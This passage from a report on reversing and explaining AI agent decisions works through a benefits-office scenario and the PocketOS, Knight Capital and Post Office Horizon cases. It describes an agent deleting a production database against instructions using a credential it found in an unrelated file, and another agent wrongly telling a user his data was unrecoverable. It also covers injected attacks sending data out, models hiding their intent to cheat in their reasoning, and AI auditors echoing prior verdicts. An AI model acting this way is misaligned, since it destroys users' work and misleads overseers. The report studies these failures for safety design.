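An action with several effects gets the class of its least reversible effect, and an action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes cover actions that work as requested, not malfunctions. They also don't measure severity. An R2 action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it, and an R4 action can be trivial.

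Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar scheme with four classes and no equivalent of R3. They argue that better planning can't remove the difficulty of undoing an action once an agent has taken it, because even the best planner can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but in practice it means an organisation that wants to be able to undo more has to change its tools rather than buy a more capable model. It could, for example, add a cancel function or move irreversible steps to the end of a process.

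They also propose a simple measure of how easily an agent can adapt when its user's instructions change partway through a task:

**reversibility ratio = tools with harmless or exactly undoable effects ÷ all tools available for the task**

The ratio is easy to calculate before an agent starts work, but it counts tools rather than how often each is used. An agent with nine lookup tools and one payment tool scores 0.9, even if half of its actions are payments. For a benefits office, a ratio based on actions would be a better guide.

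### Disagreement over the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. The irreversible tools make up 57% of the 203 that change something. These are draft ratings, made with AI assistance, and they don't show how often agents use each tool.

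Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and settled on a class for 148. Sufi's class matched the original rating for only 75 tools, and was higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools originally rated as exactly restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class.

The two sets of ratings made different assumptions about whether outsiders might notice a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count failures that might never happen. The same team produced both sets with help from AI, so the comparison can't show which is more accurate. But it shows that an action's class depends heavily on facts about the organisation that can't be inferred from a tool's name.

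Reopening a closed browser tab, for example, does not always restore unsaved text. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a simple web form, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored the text, but Safari did not. When they used a richer text editor, all three browsers lost the text. An organisation that lets an agent close tabs would have to find out whether the browsers and editors its staff use restore unsaved text.

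Tool suppliers can also attach their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the resulting class differed from the one they had assigned themselves for 118 of them. The suppliers' labels cannot show that an action is compensable. If an organisation required approval for all tools rated R2 or higher, using the suppliers' labels instead of Waghmare and Sufi's ratings would change whether 61 of the tools needed approval.

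### When restoring the past erases later work

Even if an organisation meets all three requirements when an agent acts, it can still do damage when it later restores the old state. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file, after which a second person changed a different paragraph. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but also erased the second person's work every time.

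A more selective method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. If both edits had changed the same line, it left the file alone for a person to resolve. Undoing an agent's action also erased later work in a database. An agent created a table and someone added a row to it. After the table was deleted, the database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the new row was lost.

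These were small tests with artificial data, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, so they don't show how often the problem occurs at work. But it would certainly occur in a benefits office, where restoring the payments database to its state three months ago would remove the wrong deductions along with every new claim, change of address and correct payment recorded since then.

The office would do better to correct records one at a time, restoring the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, this kind of conditional correction restored the target when nobody else had changed it, and did nothing when somebody had.

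Another precaution is to restore old data to a separate copy, alongside the live data. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the cloud hosting company Railway, describes how to rebuild a database this way as it was at a chosen moment. Staff could then compare the copy with the live database and move across only what they need. The guide also recommends practising a restoration before an emergency, because a backup is unverified until someone has restored it.

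### Undoing a chain of steps

Most automated work consists of several steps, and undoing one of them can leave the others inconsistent with each other. Database designers faced this problem long before AI agents. A conventional transaction makes a group of changes all together or not at all, and other users usually have to wait for the records involved until it finishes. That suits a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but not a process that takes hours or involves several companies.

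In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga. It splits a long process into short steps that each take effect straight away, and pairs every step with a compensating step. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, starting with the most recent. Suppose a travel agency books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no car is available:

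**book flight → book hotel → car booking fails → cancel hotel → cancel flight**

Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the benefits agent marks a claim as overpaid and then withholds money, the office should release the money before it removes the mark. Otherwise, the payment system might have a deduction with no debt attached and no rule for handling it.

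A saga can't make it as if nothing had happened, because other people can see and react to each completed step before the process ends. While the agency holds the hotel room, for example, the hotel may turn away another guest. The airline may keep a cancellation fee. Undoing a saga therefore usually means compensating for its effects rather than reversing them exactly.

### Teaching agents to roll back

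In an ordinary saga, a programmer knows the steps in advance and writes a compensating step for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write down every possible sequence beforehand. SagaLLM, a system from 2025, has a language model plan every action first, with a compensating step for each. A person checks the plan before the software turns it into code and runs it.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) propose relying on the model as little as possible for recovery. Their software logs every tool the agent uses. If an action fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed step. The developer can specify which action compensates for another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or the tool's maker can include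 this in its description. Otherwise, a language model has to guess.

One of their tests asked an agent to book flights for three people, with the third booking set up to fail. The agent had to cancel the first two bookings and leave nothing behind. Agents with no special recovery system failed all three attempts, even with written instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a more capable model, every system failed all three attempts.

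In a harder scheduling test, where a machine broke down permanently, SagaLLM kept replanning. With its usual limits removed, it used five million tokens (units of text) and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. An undo system can therefore also cause disruption. But three attempts per task are too few to rank the systems reliably, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it.

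RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown action as irreversible, which is safer for an organisation. For example, a tool that sends letters has no compensating action because nobody can recall a letter, so RAC would report that it had rolled everything back even though the letter had been sent.

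A more basic limit is that a saga rolls back only when a step fails. In the benefits office, the agent finds the claimant, withholds the money and sends the letter without error, but the reason for doing so is wrong. RAC can also look for mistakes that a developer has described in advance, but the developer may not have anticipated an employer reporting the same wages twice.

Research on undoing agents' work is still scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back decisions affected by that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback and related topics, so the low figure is unlikely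 to come from overlooking such work, although the survey doesn't cover the whole field.

Stored information also makes mistakes harder to undo. Zhai and colleagues treat an agent's memory as the easy part to undo, because software can always cut the latest steps out of its working context. But Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in summaries and other stores derived from it. If the benefits agent has saved a note that a claimant under-reports income, it may flag the same person next month even after the office repays the money, so undoing the decision has to include finding that note.

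### PocketOS and the missing database

The deletion at PocketOS, the car rental software company, shows how much recovery can depend on someone else. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what followed:

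1. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
2. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.
3. The agent sent Railway a single deletion command. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation or check whether the volume held live data.
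4. About nine seconds later, the production database was gone. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to have gone with it.

The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

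The deleted data could be restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Both men said that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of their making contact. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer got all its data back. Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete.

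According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion command had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable. In its statements, Railway doesn't make clear which copy it used or explain how PocketOS combined the recovered data with the bookings that PocketOS's customers had rebuilt by hand over the weekend. Restoring an old copy could have erased that later work.

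PocketOS recovered its data because a record existed, but it didn't know about the record and had no authority to restore it. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, this was closer to R3 than to R1, because recovery depended on a person at another company. The 30-minute figure also excludes most of the disruption, since the rental companies had already spent a working day without their bookings.

Other Railway customers couldn't count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume with the same command eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through Railway's website. The exchange ends there, so it is unclear whether anyone later recovered the data.

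After the PocketOS incident, another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same kind of rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command run inside the database had deleted the customer's data but left the volume intact. The customer was told that Railway's safeguards covered the loss of a volume, but not commands the database had carried out correctly. A backup may therefore protect against one way of losing data and not another, and a company may find this out only when it asks for help.

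Crane and Railway disagree about the credential. Crane wrote that every Railway credential had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones were available, but admitted that Railway's process for creating a credential made it hard to tell which to choose. Both accounts support giving an agent access only to what its task requires. Railway has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions made by software, and now also delays deleting backups.

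The agent ran a destructive command despite instructions not to do so unless the user asked. It then listed the rules it had broken. Such a list doesn't help recover what was lost, and an agent can also be wrong about whether the damage can be undone. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's database and told him that he couldn't restore it. The user tried anyway and got his data back. Vanlightly concludes that recovery tools should not depend on the agent that caused the problem.

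### Knight Capital and the power to cancel a trade

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had a complete record of its mistake but couldn't undo most of it. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software, which a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, later found that this server had sent a stream of unintended orders. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

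While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to send unintended orders too. By the time the firm stopped trading, it had bought and sold 397 million shares, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight couldn't simply reverse its trades, because each had another party, who had usually acted in good faith and might already have sold the shares to somebody else. It could offset its positions by trading in the opposite direction at whatever price the market offered, which is what cost it so much.

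Stock exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from earlier ones. They chose that cut-off only after the crash, so traders could not have known that afternoon which trades would stand. Later that year, the SEC approved fixed thresholds. In an incident affecting 20 or more stocks, a trade had to be at least 30% away from a reference price to be cancelled.

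Under these rules, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, because prices in the others hadn't moved far enough. The result was a disaster for Knight but fair to the people it had traded with, who could rely on a rule they knew beforehand. The exchange made the decision, not Knight. A firm that could cancel its own losing trades would be tempted to call all of them mistakes.

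A benefits office could create a similar power before it starts using an agent. Its rules might let a claimant cancel any deduction within 14 days by sending a payslip, and require staff to release the money the same day. They could also require landlords who receive rent directly from the office to disregard a late payment that the office caused. Such terms are much easier to agree before a landlord has begun to evict someone.

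### A fault found three months late

Suppose the benefits office runs its agent for three months before anyone notices that some employers have been reporting wages twice. The model has flagged 3,600 cases, and 360 of the flags are wrong. The office doesn't know which ones, so unless it can narrow the search, it has to reopen all 3,600. The work grows with every week that passes, here at 20 minutes a case:

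| Fault found after | Flags to reopen | Wrong flags among them | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 300 | 30 | 100 |
| One month | 1,200 | 120 | 400 |
| Three months | 3,600 | 360 | 1,200 |
| One year | 14,400 | 1,440 | 4,800 |

One person working 150 hours a month would need eight months to check three months of flags. Finding each wrong flag would take more than three hours, because the caseworker would also have to check nine correct ones. New flags would keep arriving during the review unless the office stopped the agent first.

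The number of wrong deductions grows steadily, but the harm to each claimant may grow faster. A claimant who is short of money for a week may borrow from a friend. After three months, the same person may have rent arrears, bank charges and a letter from the landlord's lawyer. The office has also wrongly told 360 people by letter that they owe money. It can send corrections, but some of those people will have paid, borrowed or stopped claiming.

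The office has to choose whether to check the cases before it repays anyone. If each deduction was €100, the agent withheld €360,000, including €36,000 wrongly withheld from 360 people. Checking first avoids repaying the €324,000 that people did owe, but the last of the 360 may wait months for their money. Repaying everyone at once gets the money to them immediately, but the office would then have to recover the other €324,000 again from 3,240 people who may have spent it.

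A sensible middle course is to pay first where delay would hurt most, such as when a claimant has reported rent arrears, and to search the remaining cases for the known fault. If the office's logs show which wage records produced each flag, staff can start with the cases that contain duplicate records. They should still sample the other cases, because duplicates may not be the only cause of wrong flags.

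Finding the fault sooner would take less work than any of this. Checking 100 randomly chosen flags a month takes about 33 hours and should turn up roughly ten mistakes in the first month. Three months of checks would take 100 hours, compared with 1,200 to reopen every case. The first month's checks wouldn't undo that month's deductions, but they could prevent the 240 wrong ones in the next two months.

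### Should irreversible actions always need approval?

The argument for requiring approval is that if nobody can undo an action, any harm has to be prevented beforehand. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, an agent can never take an R4 action alone. Crane, after his experience at PocketOS, similarly asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to a person's phone.

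Under this policy, the benefits office might have to check its letters more strictly than its deductions. Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of any message to an outsider as R4, so a person would have to approve all 1,200 letters a month, including ordinary ones. The deductions, which the office can repay, might count as R2 and go ahead within an approved budget. Yet a claimant may lose their home because of a wrong deduction, which is much worse than the worrying afternoon a wrong letter may cause on its own.

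When deciding which actions need approval, the office has to consider whether an action can be undone, how bad a mistake would be and how soon someone would notice it. It may be right to take an irreversible step before a reversible one. For example, a letter announcing a deduction in two weeks' time can't be unsent, but it gives the claimant a chance to object while the office can still cancel the deduction.

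Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many interruptions different approval rules would cause by applying them to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 949 of these, the researchers who made the recordings had planted instructions meant to make the agent cause harm, such as by sending data to an attacker. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. One rule required approval before any action that changes something. Another, the "session guard", also treated an action that could send data outside as irreversible once the agent had read any data. A looser rule required approval only for actions that looked severe.

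| Approval rule | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 |

The 29 harmful actions come from runs in which the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The session guard would have paused all 29, with only nine more requests than the rule covering any change. But the whole improvement comes from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading instead, the guard caught 18, the same number as the rule covering any change.

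The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody approved or refused anything. The figures therefore show where an agent would have paused, not how much harm people would have prevented. Reviewers often approve dangerous commands after a long series of safe ones, so they would probably stop fewer attacks than the figures suggest.

Classifying actions by reversibility also didn't reduce interruptions, although Waghmare and Sufi had hoped it would. Both stricter rules required about 1.6 approvals per ordinary run. When the agent could save a copy of a private file before adding to it, which made the change restorable, only one approval request was removed from the ordinary runs. Most of the other actions affected something a saved copy couldn't protect.

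Delaying an action is often a less disruptive safeguard than requiring approval. Railway's 48-hour recovery period makes a deletion reversible without interrupting anyone. The benefits office could hold letters until the evening and deductions until the day before payment, so that staff could cancel them in bulk. However, a delay protects only against mistakes that somebody notices in time. Crane found out about his missing database almost immediately, but 48 hours would not have helped an office that took three months to spot its duplicate wages.

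Limiting how many actions an agent can take helps with mistakes that nobody notices immediately. The office could let the agent make 60 deductions a day, roughly its normal number, and require a person's approval for more. That wouldn't catch the errors of a model that is wrong one time in ten, but it would stop a fault like Knight's from reaching thousands of people in an hour. The limit has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it, because written instructions failed at PocketOS.

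Having a person approve each action is worth the interruption when the action is irreversible and would do serious harm if wrong, such as deleting live records or sending a claimant's file to another organisation. These actions should be rare enough in a benefits office for staff to examine each one properly. For routine letters, the office can approve the template and the rule for sending it, cap the daily number and check a sample. Deductions need more care than their R2 rating suggests, at least until the office has shown that it can find and repay wrong ones before the claimant's rent is due.

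## Reconstructing a decision: records, replay and reasons

Before the benefits office can repay a wrong deduction, it has to reconstruct how the deduction came about. People tend to use the word "explanation" for four different kinds of account, and an organisation can often supply one without the others.

### Four meanings of "explanation"

| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Example from the benefits office |
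|---|---|---|
| Record | What happened? | A log shows that the agent withheld €100 on 3 March, after the model flagged the case |
| Replay | Does the same input give the same result again? | Staff run the case through the same version of the model and get the same flag |
| Causal account | What made the system produce this result? | Staff remove a duplicate wage record, and the flag disappears |
| Justification | Do the rules accept the result? | A caseworker shows that the claimant earned more than they reported, and that the law allows the deduction |

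Officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme knew how its calculation worked and could repeat it for any debt, but they could not justify the debts, which were unlawful.

An organisation can also justify a decision without knowing what caused it. Suppose the model flags a claimant because her employer reported the same wages twice, and a caseworker then discovers that she has an undeclared second job. The second job justifies the deduction, but if the caseworker closes the file there, nobody finds the duplicate, and the model will flag the next person whose employer makes the same mistake.

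American courts have accepted a justification of this kind in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he couldn't examine how the COMPAS risk tool calculated his score. Rost (2026) recounts in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's secret method either. The court let judges keep using the scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let a score determine the sentence. The judge could therefore justify the sentence on other grounds, but nobody in court could explain why the score was high.

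Rost argues that disclosure would solve this problem for COMPAS, since it is a simple statistical model that anyone with statistical training could follow. Disclosure does less for the most advanced AI models. They can detect tests and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's internal numbers and training logs may not be enough to establish how it behaves in ordinary use.

### What to keep about one deduction

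A sufficient record lets someone who wasn't there answer the claimant's questions. For a single deduction, it would contain the following:

| Item | What the office keeps | What staff can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The wage records as they stood that day, and any stored notes the agent retrieved | Whether the data contained a duplicate |
| Versions | The model, its settings and cut-off, and the agent's written instructions (its prompt) | Whether the office had approved this version |
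| Tool calls | Every request to the payment and letter systems, with the reply, including failures | Whether the money stopped before the letter went out |
| Permissions | What the agent's credentials allowed at that moment, and who granted them | Whether anyone had authorised a deduction without review |
| Approver | Who checked the case, what they saw, what they decided and why | Whether the caseworker could have spotted the mistake |
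| Time | When each step happened | Whether the claimant had a chance to object first |
| Outcome | What the claimant received, and any appeal or repayment | Whether the deduction was right, and whether the office put it right if not |

Several of these items are easy to record badly. Employers correct their wage reports, so a link to the current record may lead staff to data that the model never used. The office should log what a credential could do as well as its intended purpose, since the founder of PocketOS didn't know that his could delete a database. Stored notes matter because, as Ding and colleagues point out, an old summary can override fresh evidence just because the agent retrieves it more strongly.

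Palantir divides evidence about a decision into three classes. The system trace covers inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors and versions. Human judgment covers whether someone accepted, changed, rejected or escalated the result, and why. The outcome is what happened afterwards. Palantir says none of the three can substitute for the others.

This is a vendor's scheme for customers who want to improve their operations with its software, but the separation is sound. A perfect trace of 1,200 deductions would not show that 120 were wrong, because somebody has to check payslips or hear an appeal to find that out. Palantir's design puts permissions outside the three classes, so an office that kept only those classes could show that a caseworker had accepted a deduction, but not that the caseworker had the power to approve it.

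A full record also contains a lot of private information. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for safety engineers that addresses this by keeping no full text by default. For each call to a language model, the tool logs the time, the amount of text, and hashes of the prompt and the response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

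If someone later produces a copy of the prompt, the hash can prove that it is the one the model received. But nobody can recover the prompt from the hash once every copy has been deleted. The benefits office would have to keep the text itself and restrict who can read it, because a claimant can't check a wage record from its hash.

### Why running it again may not work

Staff can test a record by replaying the decision and checking whether they get the same result. Replaying a fixed rule takes only arithmetic. The office can usually repeat a result from the predictive model that flags claimants if it has kept the model version and the inputs. The agent's decisions are harder to replay because it relies on a language model.

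A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is and picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

In practice, running the same prompt again at temperature zero often doesn't produce the same text. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd.

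The cause is that a server processes requests from several customers together, in batches whose size changes with demand. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. An answer about a claimant can therefore depend on how busy the supplier's servers were.

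Engineers can prevent this. When the lab used software that added the numbers in the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, although the lab's basic version ran more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproduction is a tractable engineering problem and that no fundamental limit rules it out. But the result holds only for one type of chip and one version of the software, and an office that buys a model as an online service controls neither.

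The office also cannot always keep the model and its settings constant. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) warns that repeated calls to nominally the same model can return different outputs because the supplier has updated it without documenting the change. Suppliers also retire old versions, so a claimant who appeals after a year may be asking about a model that nobody outside the supplier can run.

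Evidence suggests that the variation is usually small. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and colleagues in which more than 98% of tokens were identical when researchers regenerated a text with fixed settings. That is enough to detect a supplier that has secretly substituted another model. It gives less assurance about an individual case, because the few tokens that differ may include the word that determines whether the agent withholds money.

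The paper's test reproduced computer code perfectly but not prose, and the paper lowered the required match for prose to 10% of characters. Texts from different suppliers' models matched at 11.4% on average, so meeting this threshold could hardly show which model had written a letter.

A more workable method is to record the model's answers and replay everything around them. *Causal Agent Replay* stores each answer, then reruns the ordinary software that acted on it. It separately measures how often the model produces the same action when rerun. Suppose the benefits office let its agent decide doubtful cases, and 100 reruns of one case produced a deduction 83 times. The office would learn that the claimant lost money in a decision that might have gone the other way. The 17 mismatches wouldn't show that the log was false, and the deduction could still be wrong even if all 100 reruns had matched.

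### Does a model's stated reasoning reflect its real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An office could save this text and send it to the claimant as the reason for the decision. Whether it should do so depends on whether the text describes what actually drove the answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines the property by the route that information takes. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters in the prompt affects the answer by way of the written steps:

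**prompt → written reasoning → answer**

In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut:

**prompt → answer**

The written steps can then look sensible, and even agree with the answer, without having produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that an explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine. A letter to a claimant that mentions her wages but omits a note from an old fraud inquiry would fail this test if the note had changed the decision.

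Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint. Averaged across them, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. For many kinds of hint, the rate was below 20%, the level that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites.

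Those two models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The hint test also shows only that a model left something out, not whether the steps it did write affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the model carries it through to the answer. If the answer stays the same, the written steps had no effect on it. How much the steps mattered depended on the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work with a similar conclusion, that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer.

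This is awkward for a benefits office because a current model can easily compare two wage reports and may not need to write anything down to reach its conclusion. The reasons it then gives could have played no part in reaching that conclusion.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked. In some cases the model started from an answer the user had suggested and made up plausible steps leading to it. This was visible in the trace but not in the text the model wrote. The paper also reports that, under too much training pressure to produce acceptable reasoning, models learned to hide their intention to cheat while continuing to cheat.

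Asking a second AI to check the reasoning may not help. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether AI auditors could trace a mistake to its origin in a chain of agents. The auditors received the same observations with and without a clause stating what an earlier agent had concluded. When no agent had identified the true origin, adding the clause made the auditors' success rate collapse, because they relayed the conclusion instead of checking it. An office that uses an AI auditor should therefore show it the evidence before any verdict.

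The most direct way to get a causal account is to change one fact and run the case again. Suppose staff rerun the doubtful case without the duplicate wage record, and the agent makes the deduction in 12 runs out of 100 instead of 83, so the duplicate clearly mattered. If they change the claimant's postcode instead and get 80, they have learned very little, since two sets of unchanged runs could easily differ by that much. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* therefore rules out reporting any effect smaller than the variation between unchanged runs.

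The method can miss a cause if either of two faults is enough to trigger the flag. If the wage record is duplicated and the date of birth is also wrong, correcting only one may leave the flag in place. Staff would have to correct both together to find the cause.

### Logs and explanations in European law

The EU's AI Act treats records separately from explanations. Article 12 covers records, and requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. The Act sets no such list for benefits systems, so a benefits office could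 comply with Article 12 and still have no record of who authorised its AI agent to withhold money.

Article 19 requires suppliers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. If all the logs are on the supplier's servers, the office may have nothing of its own to show a claimant.

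Faults can also take much longer than six months to surface. If the benefits office discovered its duplicate wages after a year but had kept logs only for the six-month minimum, it would have no logs for about half of the 14,400 flags it had to reopen, including about 720 wrong ones. A public body needs to keep its records for at least as long as it may pursue a debt.

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will give people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it goes further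 than the GDPR's rules on decisions by software alone. But because it concerns the procedure and the decision, an office could satisfy it by explaining that a model flagged the case, a caseworker approved it, and the reported wages were too low, without finding out why the model flagged the case.

The Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's own right to an explanation as more demanding. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. She asked how the agency had reached that rating. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because she could not have understood either. The court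 suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That suggestion resembles the test of changing one fact and running the case again, so a company needs a working copy of its model to follow it. It is less useful to someone whose data are wrong. A claimant who learns that she would have kept her money if her wages had been €200 lower still has to see the wage records to discover that the office counted €200 twice.

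The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company that claims this protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The defendant in *Loomis* had no comparable review, because the Wisconsin judges ruled without seeing the method.

### Horizon: when courts trusted the computer

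In Britain, people went to prison because they could not reconstruct what an accounting system had done. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, who ran them as independent traders. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold £20,000 and the till contained £15,000, the Post Office treated the subpostmaster as liable for the missing £5,000.

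Many of these shortfalls did not exist. Horizon had faults that could make a branch's accounts wrong, but subpostmasters could see only their own figures. Some paid the difference from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next morning, and then faced charges of false accounting. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* dates the Post Office's prosecutions from 2000 to 2015. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900.

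A recent change in English law had made such cases easier to bring. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office called this requirement "somewhat onerous". Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

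The presumption can be rebutted, but Fujitsu held the evidence that might have done so. The company kept detailed audit data on transactions, and the Post Office brought many prosecutions without obtaining it. A subpostmaster who suspected a fault had to prove it without access to the system.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000. A Post Office lawyer had received a document about a fault in Horizon three days before the trial, but her defence had not. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

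A group of 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Because of the second finding, an entry under a subpostmaster's name no longer proved that the subpostmaster had made it. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. That law did not cover cases brought by the government's benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters. The department's reviews of those prosecutions were still delayed in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

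Capture, an earlier Post Office program, is a case where the records have gone altogether. It ran on separate computers and relied on floppy disks. The campaigner Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had no information about the system when he first raised the matter (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). People who came forward helped him and others piece together how it had worked. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal, although the convicted woman had died.

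The presumption still applies despite the scandal that discredited it. The government took evidence on reform from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. Her amendment, published on Parallel Parliament, would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable.

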